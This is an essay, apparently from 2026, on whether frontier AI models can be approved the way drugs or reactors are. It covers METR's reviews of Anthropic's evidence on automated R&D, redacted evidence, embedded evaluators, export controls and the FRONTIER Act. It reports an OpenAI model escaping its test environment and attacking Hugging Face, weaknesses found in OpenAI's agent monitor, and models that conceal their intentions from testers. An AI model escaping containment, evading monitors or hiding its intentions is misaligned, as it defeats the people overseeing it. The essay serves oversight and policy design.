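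METR's next review of Anthropic's evidence on automated research went deeper. Anthropic watches for signs that AI is speeding up its own research, because models that help to build their successors could leave less time to notice a danger. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up this work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same document, where its central estimate was just below two and it thought it "plausible we do exceed this factor".

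METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It would be hard to prosecute the public statement as false, because Anthropic's central estimate was below two. METR could criticize the statement because it had read the private version, which included doubts that the public version omitted.

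METR's own *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that the main statistical analysis gave a factor of 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. But that interval allowed only for uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The error estimates in a dossier should therefore cover analysts' choices as well as sampling error.

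Readers cannot check most of this work. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between safety and improving its models, before METR reached any conclusion about the split.

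When a committee of British MPs asked for the unredacted report, Anthropic refused. White (2026), writing for Anthropic in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, conceded that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Congress should subpoena the company. Anthropic's worry about helping competitors is a poor reason to withhold evidence from a public body that can keep it confidential, though it is a fair reason not to publish everything. Drug companies routinely give the FDA their trade secrets.

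According to Bot Mutiny, the METR team amounted to about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. That is around 1,100 hours, or a seventh of the time the FDA spends on a new drug, and METR examined only one kind of risk. Other reviews have been much lighter. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, questionnaire answers and an interview with an employee. METR had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although it made no redactions.

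These reviewers described their limits openly, which is more than most company-funded auditors do. But their methods depend on the developer's good faith. After an earlier review in 2025, METR acknowledged that its practices would not stand up to a developer trying to game them. A regulator would have to assume that some developer will eventually try to do so.

### Reviewers who need an invitation

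Developers still decide who may examine their models. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute. In December, a Foreign Office minister said in a written answer, published by the UK Parliament as *USA* (2026), that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". It evidently does so only when the developer agrees.

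Outside evaluators did get more access in the autumn. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR was getting "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations that would send assessors to work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive.

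Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks from early December examining how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks. They will see models' raw reasoning, many transcripts from earlier runs and some of the company's safety cases. These materials cover several parts of the dossier that outsiders seldom get.

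OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

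The Apollo Research project is larger. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six spending four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. The team will look at training and internal use as well as formal tests, and it has the right to explain publicly what limited its work. Neither pilot had produced findings by early December.

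Bot Mutiny reports that in an earlier exercise, in July, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent three weeks probing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected the working system, but METR has not verified this. An agency would want the assessors to retest the system.

### The export controls and the limited launch of GPT-5.6

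The US government has restricted models without explaining what testing would have satisfied it. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including those inside the United States. Kahn (2026) reported that Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone. METR had published its evaluation of Mythos 5 three days before the order, but the evaluation covered the automation of research rather than the security concerns that prompted the order.

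Four members of the House, two from each party, asked the department for its technical evaluations and its legal authority. *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, from Sam Liccardo's office, says they also wanted the "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" behind the decision, and the conditions for restoring access. They asked for an answer by 26 June.

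The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew the controls on 30 June. He cited an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export law, diversion means that a product ends up with someone who should not have it. Lutnick also wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributes the withdrawal to safeguards the company had added.

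Those explanations could all be true, but none identifies a test that the models failed in early June and passed by the end of the month. Another developer could not tell from them what to test, how well its safeguards had to perform, or whether its users' nationality mattered more than either.

The government requested, but did not order, a limited start to the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which included Sol. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI showed officials the models' capabilities in advance and began with a limited preview on 26 June. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The government published no criteria for the restriction or the clearance. It also did not publish the framework it completed in August, which might have supplied some.

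These episodes show that a government can stop a model's release within a day and allow it again within weeks, but they reveal almost nothing about whether it can judge AI testing. Officials may have tested all these models carefully, but without anything like the FDA's complete response letters, outsiders can't compare the officials' reasoning with the evidence.

### What would show that reviewers are ready

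An agency could start by checking whether reviewers agree. It could give the same dossier to three teams that do not confer, and ask each whether the model is dangerous and whether the evidence is adequate. It needs both answers because METR agreed with Anthropic on the first question in May but disagreed on the second. If the teams often reached opposite verdicts on adequacy, a developer's chance of approval would depend on which team it got.

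Three teams can agree and all be wrong, so reviewers also need problems with known answers. Researchers could train some models to have a dangerous ability that appears only under certain conditions, and mix them with harmless ones. Testers would then try to pick out the dangerous models without knowing which they were. If they caught ten out of ten, their true miss rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, by the same arithmetic as for the 3,000 refusals. To bring that limit below 10 per cent, they would have to catch about 30 out of 30, without wrongly flagging many harmless models. A hidden ability that researchers planted may be easier to find than one that arose by itself, so even a perfect score would somewhat overstate the testers' ability to find real dangers.

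An agency could use forecasts to test evaluators on real products. Before each release, evaluators would predict how many of the break-in exercises the model will solve six months later, once people have found better tools and ways round its refusals. They would give a range they think has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true result. If about nine in ten of those ranges turned out to contain it, the agency could rely on the evaluators' margins. If only half did, the agency would know to widen the margins, and by roughly how much.

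Common standards would make such comparisons easier. Transluce plans to report its working conditions at OpenAI under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum on the minimum conditions for an evaluation. Britain's institute intends to publish details of new international technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. These standards can specify what access reviewers should have and what they should report, but determining whether a test predicts harm requires a record of predictions and outcomes.

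Reviewers will probably be able to judge tests for some dangers well before others. Break-in exercises are easy to repeat and usually have a clear result, so an agency could build up a useful record on them within a year or so. Trials that measure how much a model helps people with laboratory work need hundreds of volunteers and months of work for each new generation of models. Tests of whether a model conceals its intentions may be the last to become reliable, because a model good at concealment will produce much the same transcripts as one with nothing to hide.

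## Whether a general-purpose model is a product that can be approved

Even a reliable test applies only to the version of the model that the testers used. By the time an agency has read the results, the developer may have retrained the model, given it new tools or changed the software that monitors it. An agency regulating AI would have to define exactly what it had approved and how much of that the developer could change before applying for approval again.

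### What drug approval depends on

Carpenter and Ezell describe the conditions that make approval regulation workable for drugs. Some of these conditions hold, at least in part, for the most capable AI models.

| Condition | Drugs | The most capable AI models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator can identify the product | A molecule, which the company registers before human trials | Partly: models have names and versions, but people use a changing mix of model, tools and safeguards |
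| It can identify the company | The company that files the dossier | Yes for developers that train the models, often not for businesses that adapt them |
| Tests measure the risk | Known harms, such as liver damage, and standard statistics | For some dangers, such as break-ins, but hardly at all for concealment |
| It can see testing | Trials need registration, clinics and volunteers | Only if developers keep logs and share them |
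| It can see development | Doctors, pharmacies and insurers would notice an unapproved drug | Probably for large training runs, but not for later changes |
| The industry's structure helps | A manageable number of companies, and licensed professions that control use | Few leading developers, but nobody with a doctor's role |

Carpenter and Ezell wrote in 2024 that their analysis should not be read as an "impossibility result", since new policies or changes in the industry could supply what was missing. Congress could help define the product, for example. A drug is easy to identify partly because the law created categories such as "new molecular entity". Developers could also make their testing visible by logging every evaluation.

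Development will be harder to watch. A large training run needs a data centre full of chips, so whoever supplies the computing power could report it. Retraining a finished model takes far less computing power, so it could go unreported. Foreign models are a further problem because anyone can download them, whereas customs officers can seize an unapproved pill. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think that international agreement matters much more for AI than for drugs.

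A stable product also lets a regulator pool evidence. Thousands of patients take the same molecule, so reports of their side effects can be combined. If a model fails dangerously once in 10 million conversations and has 30 million conversations in three months, the developer should expect about three failures and has only a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. If the developer releases six versions in that time, each with 5 million conversations, any one version has a 61 per cent chance of showing no failure. The regulator could still combine the reports, but only if it knew that the versions were similar in the ways that affect the failure.

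### What companies may change after approval

The FDA approves a drug for particular uses, which appear on its label along with the dose and the warnings. Doctors may prescribe it for other uses, but the manufacturer may not promote it for them. To add a use or make a major change to the manufacturing process, the manufacturer files a supplement and waits for approval. For many moderate changes, it notifies the FDA and can go ahead after 30 days. It lists minor changes in an annual report. It can usually strengthen a warning immediately, while the FDA reviews the new wording.

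A pesticide label legally binds the user as well as the company. It specifies which crops or places a person may treat, how much to apply and what protective clothing to wear. A company that wants to add a crop to the label has to apply to the EPA, which may ask for more data on residues or wildlife.

Nuclear plants change constantly as equipment wears out. Under an NRC rule, 10 CFR 50.59, the operator can make a change without the agency's permission if the change does not alter the technical limits in its licence and passes eight further tests. For example, the change must not more than minimally increase the likelihood or consequences of an accident, or make possible a type of accident not already analysed. The operator keeps its reasoning on file and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years.

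Letting the operator decide whether a change needs NRC approval saves a lot of work, but the operator may judge wrongly. By early 2011 Southern California Edison had installed new steam generators in both working reactors at its San Onofre plant. It had obtained NRC approval for some related changes, but concluded under 10 CFR 50.59 that it could replace the generators without approval. In January 2012 a tube leaked in a generator that had run for less than a year. Inspections found premature wear in thousands of tubes, and neither reactor ran again.

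### Fine-tuning, tools and open weights

An AI agency could approve a configuration, meaning a particular version of a model with specified tools, safeguards and means of access. This would be more like licensing one reactor at one site than approving a drug molecule. The agency could then use a version of the NRC's test to decide which later changes need its approval.

| Change | What the developer would have to do |
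|---|---|
| Adding a refusal or a stricter monitor | Add it at once and send test results afterwards |
| Fine-tuning, or light retraining, that keeps every dangerous-ability score within the approved range | Go ahead and keep the records |
| Adding a web browser, longer running times or many copies working together | Rerun the affected tests, and wait for approval if any score leaves the range |
| Letting customers fine-tune the model | Wait for approval |
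| Publishing the weights | Submit a new application |

The agency should compare each update with the last version it reviewed, not with the update before. Suppose it approved a model that solved 5 of the 50 break-in exercises, and it allows without review any update that solves at most one more than the version before it. After ten updates, the model could solve 15, and no one outside the company would have examined it since the approval.

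Tools can change what a model does without changing the model. A model that can only write text might explain how to attack a network. If it is connected to a browser and a command line, it becomes an agent that can carry out the attack step by step, retrying any steps that fail. The developer may not know when a customer makes that connection. The agency could require the developer to test the model with the tools customers are likely to add, and to monitor its own servers for dangerous uses.

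Approving a model for particular uses would work less well. A hospital might respect a "not for diagnosis" label, as a farmer respects a pesticide label, but criminals would ignore a "not for hacking" label. For the worst dangers, approval has to depend on things the developer controls, such as who gets access and whether software monitors how they use the model.

The developer loses that control when it publishes the weights. People can remove the refusals, add tools and run the model without monitoring, so the agency would have to judge the model with the modifications others could make. Testers might spend a fixed budget, say $100,000, trying to retrain it for a dangerous task. Even if they failed, that result would become less reassuring as retraining became cheaper and people found better methods. The agency could not withdraw the model after publication, so it should require that what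 its testers achieved fall well short of what it would tolerate.

### Where the FRONTIER Act draws its lines

The July version of the FRONTIER Act applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The House bill counts the original training and later fine-tuning together, so a model that took 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations to train would exceed the threshold after another 10²⁵ of fine-tuning. Counting both is sensible because developers now do much more of the work after the first stage of training.

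In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that any threshold based on training compute is a poor guide to danger. They find nothing in the research literature to suggest that models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations are especially likely to be catastrophic. Their example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding. OpenAI had trained it to reason before answering, and models of this kind do better when they have more computing power for that reasoning. A training threshold doesn't account for this added computing power or for the effect of running hundreds of small models together.

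Measuring the computing used in training can be difficult too. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the computing it used to generate artificial training data or to repeat a run that crashed. If a model keeps learning while people use it, its training never ends. Regulators can answer such questions, but a developer close to the threshold will prefer answers that keep its model below it.

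Under the July bill, the Under Secretary for AI Security could raise the threshold but not lower it. Raising it would keep the law from covering ordinary models as computing gets cheaper, but better training methods could let capable models fall below it. If those methods halved the computing needed for a given ability each year, then in two years developers could match a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today using only 5 × 10²⁵, half the threshold. The bill should let the Under Secretary lower the threshold as well as raise it.

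A U.S. Senate bill from July 2026 defines the models it covers by ability instead. It applies to a model, or a system of several models, that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security or public safety. This definition is much more closely tied to the danger, and it accounts for tools and fine-tuning. But someone has to test a model to find out whether the law applies to it, and Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would give developers a reason not to test. Congress could reduce that problem by using a computing threshold to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide which need closer review.

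The FRONTIER bill uses the term "substantial modification" for changes after release. It defines this as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature, offering fine-tuning or releasing the weights, that "necessitates" a new assessment of catastrophic risk. This definition is close to circular, since a developer needs to know whether a change is substantial to know whether to assess it. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write clearer criteria. The developer would have to publish a new transparency report for a substantial change but would not need permission.

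The definition also leaves room for argument about retraining. A developer that makes a model much better at hacking but offers it to the same customers in the same way might say that deployment has not changed. The criteria should therefore cover changes in what a model can do as well as in how people access it. The eight tests in the NRC's rule would be a useful starting point.

### How the FDA handles AI in medical devices

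The FDA has authorised about 1,450 medical devices that use AI, mostly for reading scans and other images, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most reached the market because the FDA found them "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. The agency's rules assume that a device will stay largely the same after review, so a company that changes its device generally has to make another submission.

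Congress created an exception for AI devices in 2022. A company can include a predetermined change control plan in its application, describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. Suppose its software finds lung tumours on X-rays. The plan might let the company retrain the software on images from new scanners if it still finds at least 92 per cent of tumours in a fixed set of test images and raises no more false alarms than before. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those updates without a new submission as long as the device remains safe and effective.

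Such plans work because the software does one task and the company knows what counts as a mistake. The developer of a general-purpose model could write a plan for making the model cheaper to run or better at refusing. But the developer could hardly write one for the abilities the next round of training will produce, because it does not know what they will be.

Generative AI, which produces text or images in response to open-ended requests, gives the FDA a similar problem. The Congressional Research Service found that, as of June 2026, the agency did not appear to have authorised any device that used it. In March, however, the FDA had given RecovryAI's app for patients "breakthrough" status, which offers extra help with development and review.

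On 18 August the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes in detail. In the paper, the FDA asked the public questions, with comments due by 19 October, but did not change its policy. The paper does not settle whether the FDA would need new legal powers to carry out its ideas.

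The paper suggests judging a device's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. The FDA compares its proposed review to the way doctors are trained and evaluated. A device would first take tests of medical knowledge, safety and communication. The company would then check it in realistic conditions, for example by running it alongside a clinic's normal work without letting its answers affect patients. An AI agency could do the same with a model meant to run part of a power grid, comparing its decisions with the operators' for a month before connecting it to the grid.

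Many of these devices run on a model from another company, which may not want to share its secrets with device makers. The FDA asks whether model developers could voluntarily send it a confidential file that device makers could cite in their own applications. One file might support 50 devices, which would save everyone work. But the file would go out of date whenever the developer updated the model, and the FDA also asks how device makers would notice. The file should name the exact version of the model, and before changing the model, the developer should have to warn every company that relies on the file.

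The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the device is monitored more closely afterwards. This makes sense for a tool that drafts notes for a doctor, because its mistakes are frequent enough to measure and usually minor enough to correct. It makes much less sense for a model that might help someone start an epidemic, because monitoring would detect the danger only after the harm had begun.

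Companies also have to do the monitoring they promise. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of new drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies and had submitted another 8 for review. An AI agency that accepted this trade would need the same safeguard as for unfinished tests, an approval that lapses unless the results arrive.

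### Danger before release

A drug that fails its trials can be stored without hurting anyone, but an unreleased AI model can still cause harm because, as Carpenter and Ezell point out, someone may steal it. The stolen copy would also lack the monitoring and access controls that approval might have depended on. Refusing to approve a model therefore doesn't remove the danger unless the developer also secures or deletes the weights. The developer may also be using the unapproved model internally, perhaps to write the code for its successor.

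Testing can be dangerous too. An OpenAI model escaped its test environment and attacked systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes this as an "unprecedented" cyber incident. In July 2026, after the incident, members of the House proposed a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was seeking to add rules on containing models to that act.

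An agency that insisted on better tests could make such accidents more likely. Removing a model's refusals and giving it an intruder's tools and a hundred attempts improves a break-in test, but also makes it easier for the model to escape. The agency would need to review how the developer planned to contain the model as well as what it planned to measure.

The July FRONTIER bill deals with some of this. Large developers would have to send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and independent verifiers would have to cover internal use when they assess the very largest developers. Developers would also have to report a theft of weights or a loss of control within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt, which would cover escapes that the Illinois law leaves out. But the bill would not have anyone review a dangerous test before it started.

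Drug law has a precedent for this in the FDA's 30-day review of a company's plan for its first human trial. Permission to run the trial does not mean that the drug works or that the company may sell it. An AI agency could similarly require a containment plan before the riskiest tests, covering which computers the model could reach, who would watch it, and how they would shut it down. Waiting 30 days before every test would take too long, but the agency could approve a test environment once and let the developer reuse it.

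A reactor construction permit is closer to permission for a large training run. Under the NRC's older two-step process, a company gets a permit to build a reactor and later a separate licence to operate it. The NRC can grant the construction permit while some safety questions are still open, if the company describes the research that will settle them by the time the plant is finished.

Labour unions challenged this approach in the 1950s, when the Atomic Energy Commission let a group of companies start building the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit. The unions argued that the commission would find it hard to refuse an operating licence after the companies had spent so much on the plant. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that the commission could postpone its final decision on safety. The reactor got its licence, and in 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant and some of the fuel melted, although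 nobody was hurt.

The unions' worry applies to AI, although the accident does not prove that the commission gave in to pressure. A developer that has spent a billion dollars on training will press hard for permission to release the model. Unlike an unfinished reactor, which has no nuclear fuel in it, a model gains abilities throughout its training. A permit for a training run would therefore need to specify when the developer must stop and test the model, and which results would prevent training from continuing. The agency should settle these terms before the developer has spent most of the money.

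### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose choosing which rules apply by a company's size rather than a model's properties. They wrote the paper before Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. For example, they suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development. Regulators would examine everything such a company does that could be dangerous, including how it trains, stores and uses its models.

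They compare AI developers with banks. A drug on a pharmacy shelf rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later, but a mistake inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. An AI developer can likewise make its model more dangerous by weakening a monitor or failing to notice a saboteur on its staff. Some dangers also involve several models, such as a capable agent that knows little about biology and a weak model trained on dangerous biological data. A regulator that assessed each model separately could miss what they could do together.

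The comparison with drugs is a little too simple, because the FDA and the NRC regulate companies as well as approving what they make or run. The FDA inspects factories because companies can spoil a good product. Contaminated batches of heparin, a blood thinner that had been in use for decades, probably killed dozens of patients in 2007 and 2008. The NRC keeps inspectors at every operating nuclear plant.

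Bank supervision is also expensive and imperfect. Carpenter and Ezell cite a figure of more than 60,000 government bank examiners, and note that stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a large enough fall in house prices. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors had noticed many of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them in time.

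An AI supervisor with no say over individual models might have the same difficulty. Its strongest penalty would be to suspend the company, which could cut off hundreds of millions of users and the businesses that depend on its models. Officials would hesitate to do that over one weak evaluation. Refusing a single new model would be much easier, because customers could keep using the old one while the developer repeated the test.

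Congress could use company size to decide which developers must deal with the agency and still require approval of particular models. The July FRONTIER bill partly relies on company size. Its middle tier covers developers that have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, and that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who sponsored the bill, praised it for "focusing only on the handful of companies" with the most powerful models, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. A company that spent $2 billion on smaller models that work together would be exempt. Congress could close that gap by letting either company size or training compute bring a developer under the law.

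A spending threshold would still miss a small business that downloads a powerful model and retrains it for a few thousand dollars. Lowering the threshold enough to catch that business would also catch thousands of harmless start-ups, more than an agency could inspect. An agency could better control this danger when the original developer is deciding whether to publish the weights, because one identifiable company still has the only copy.
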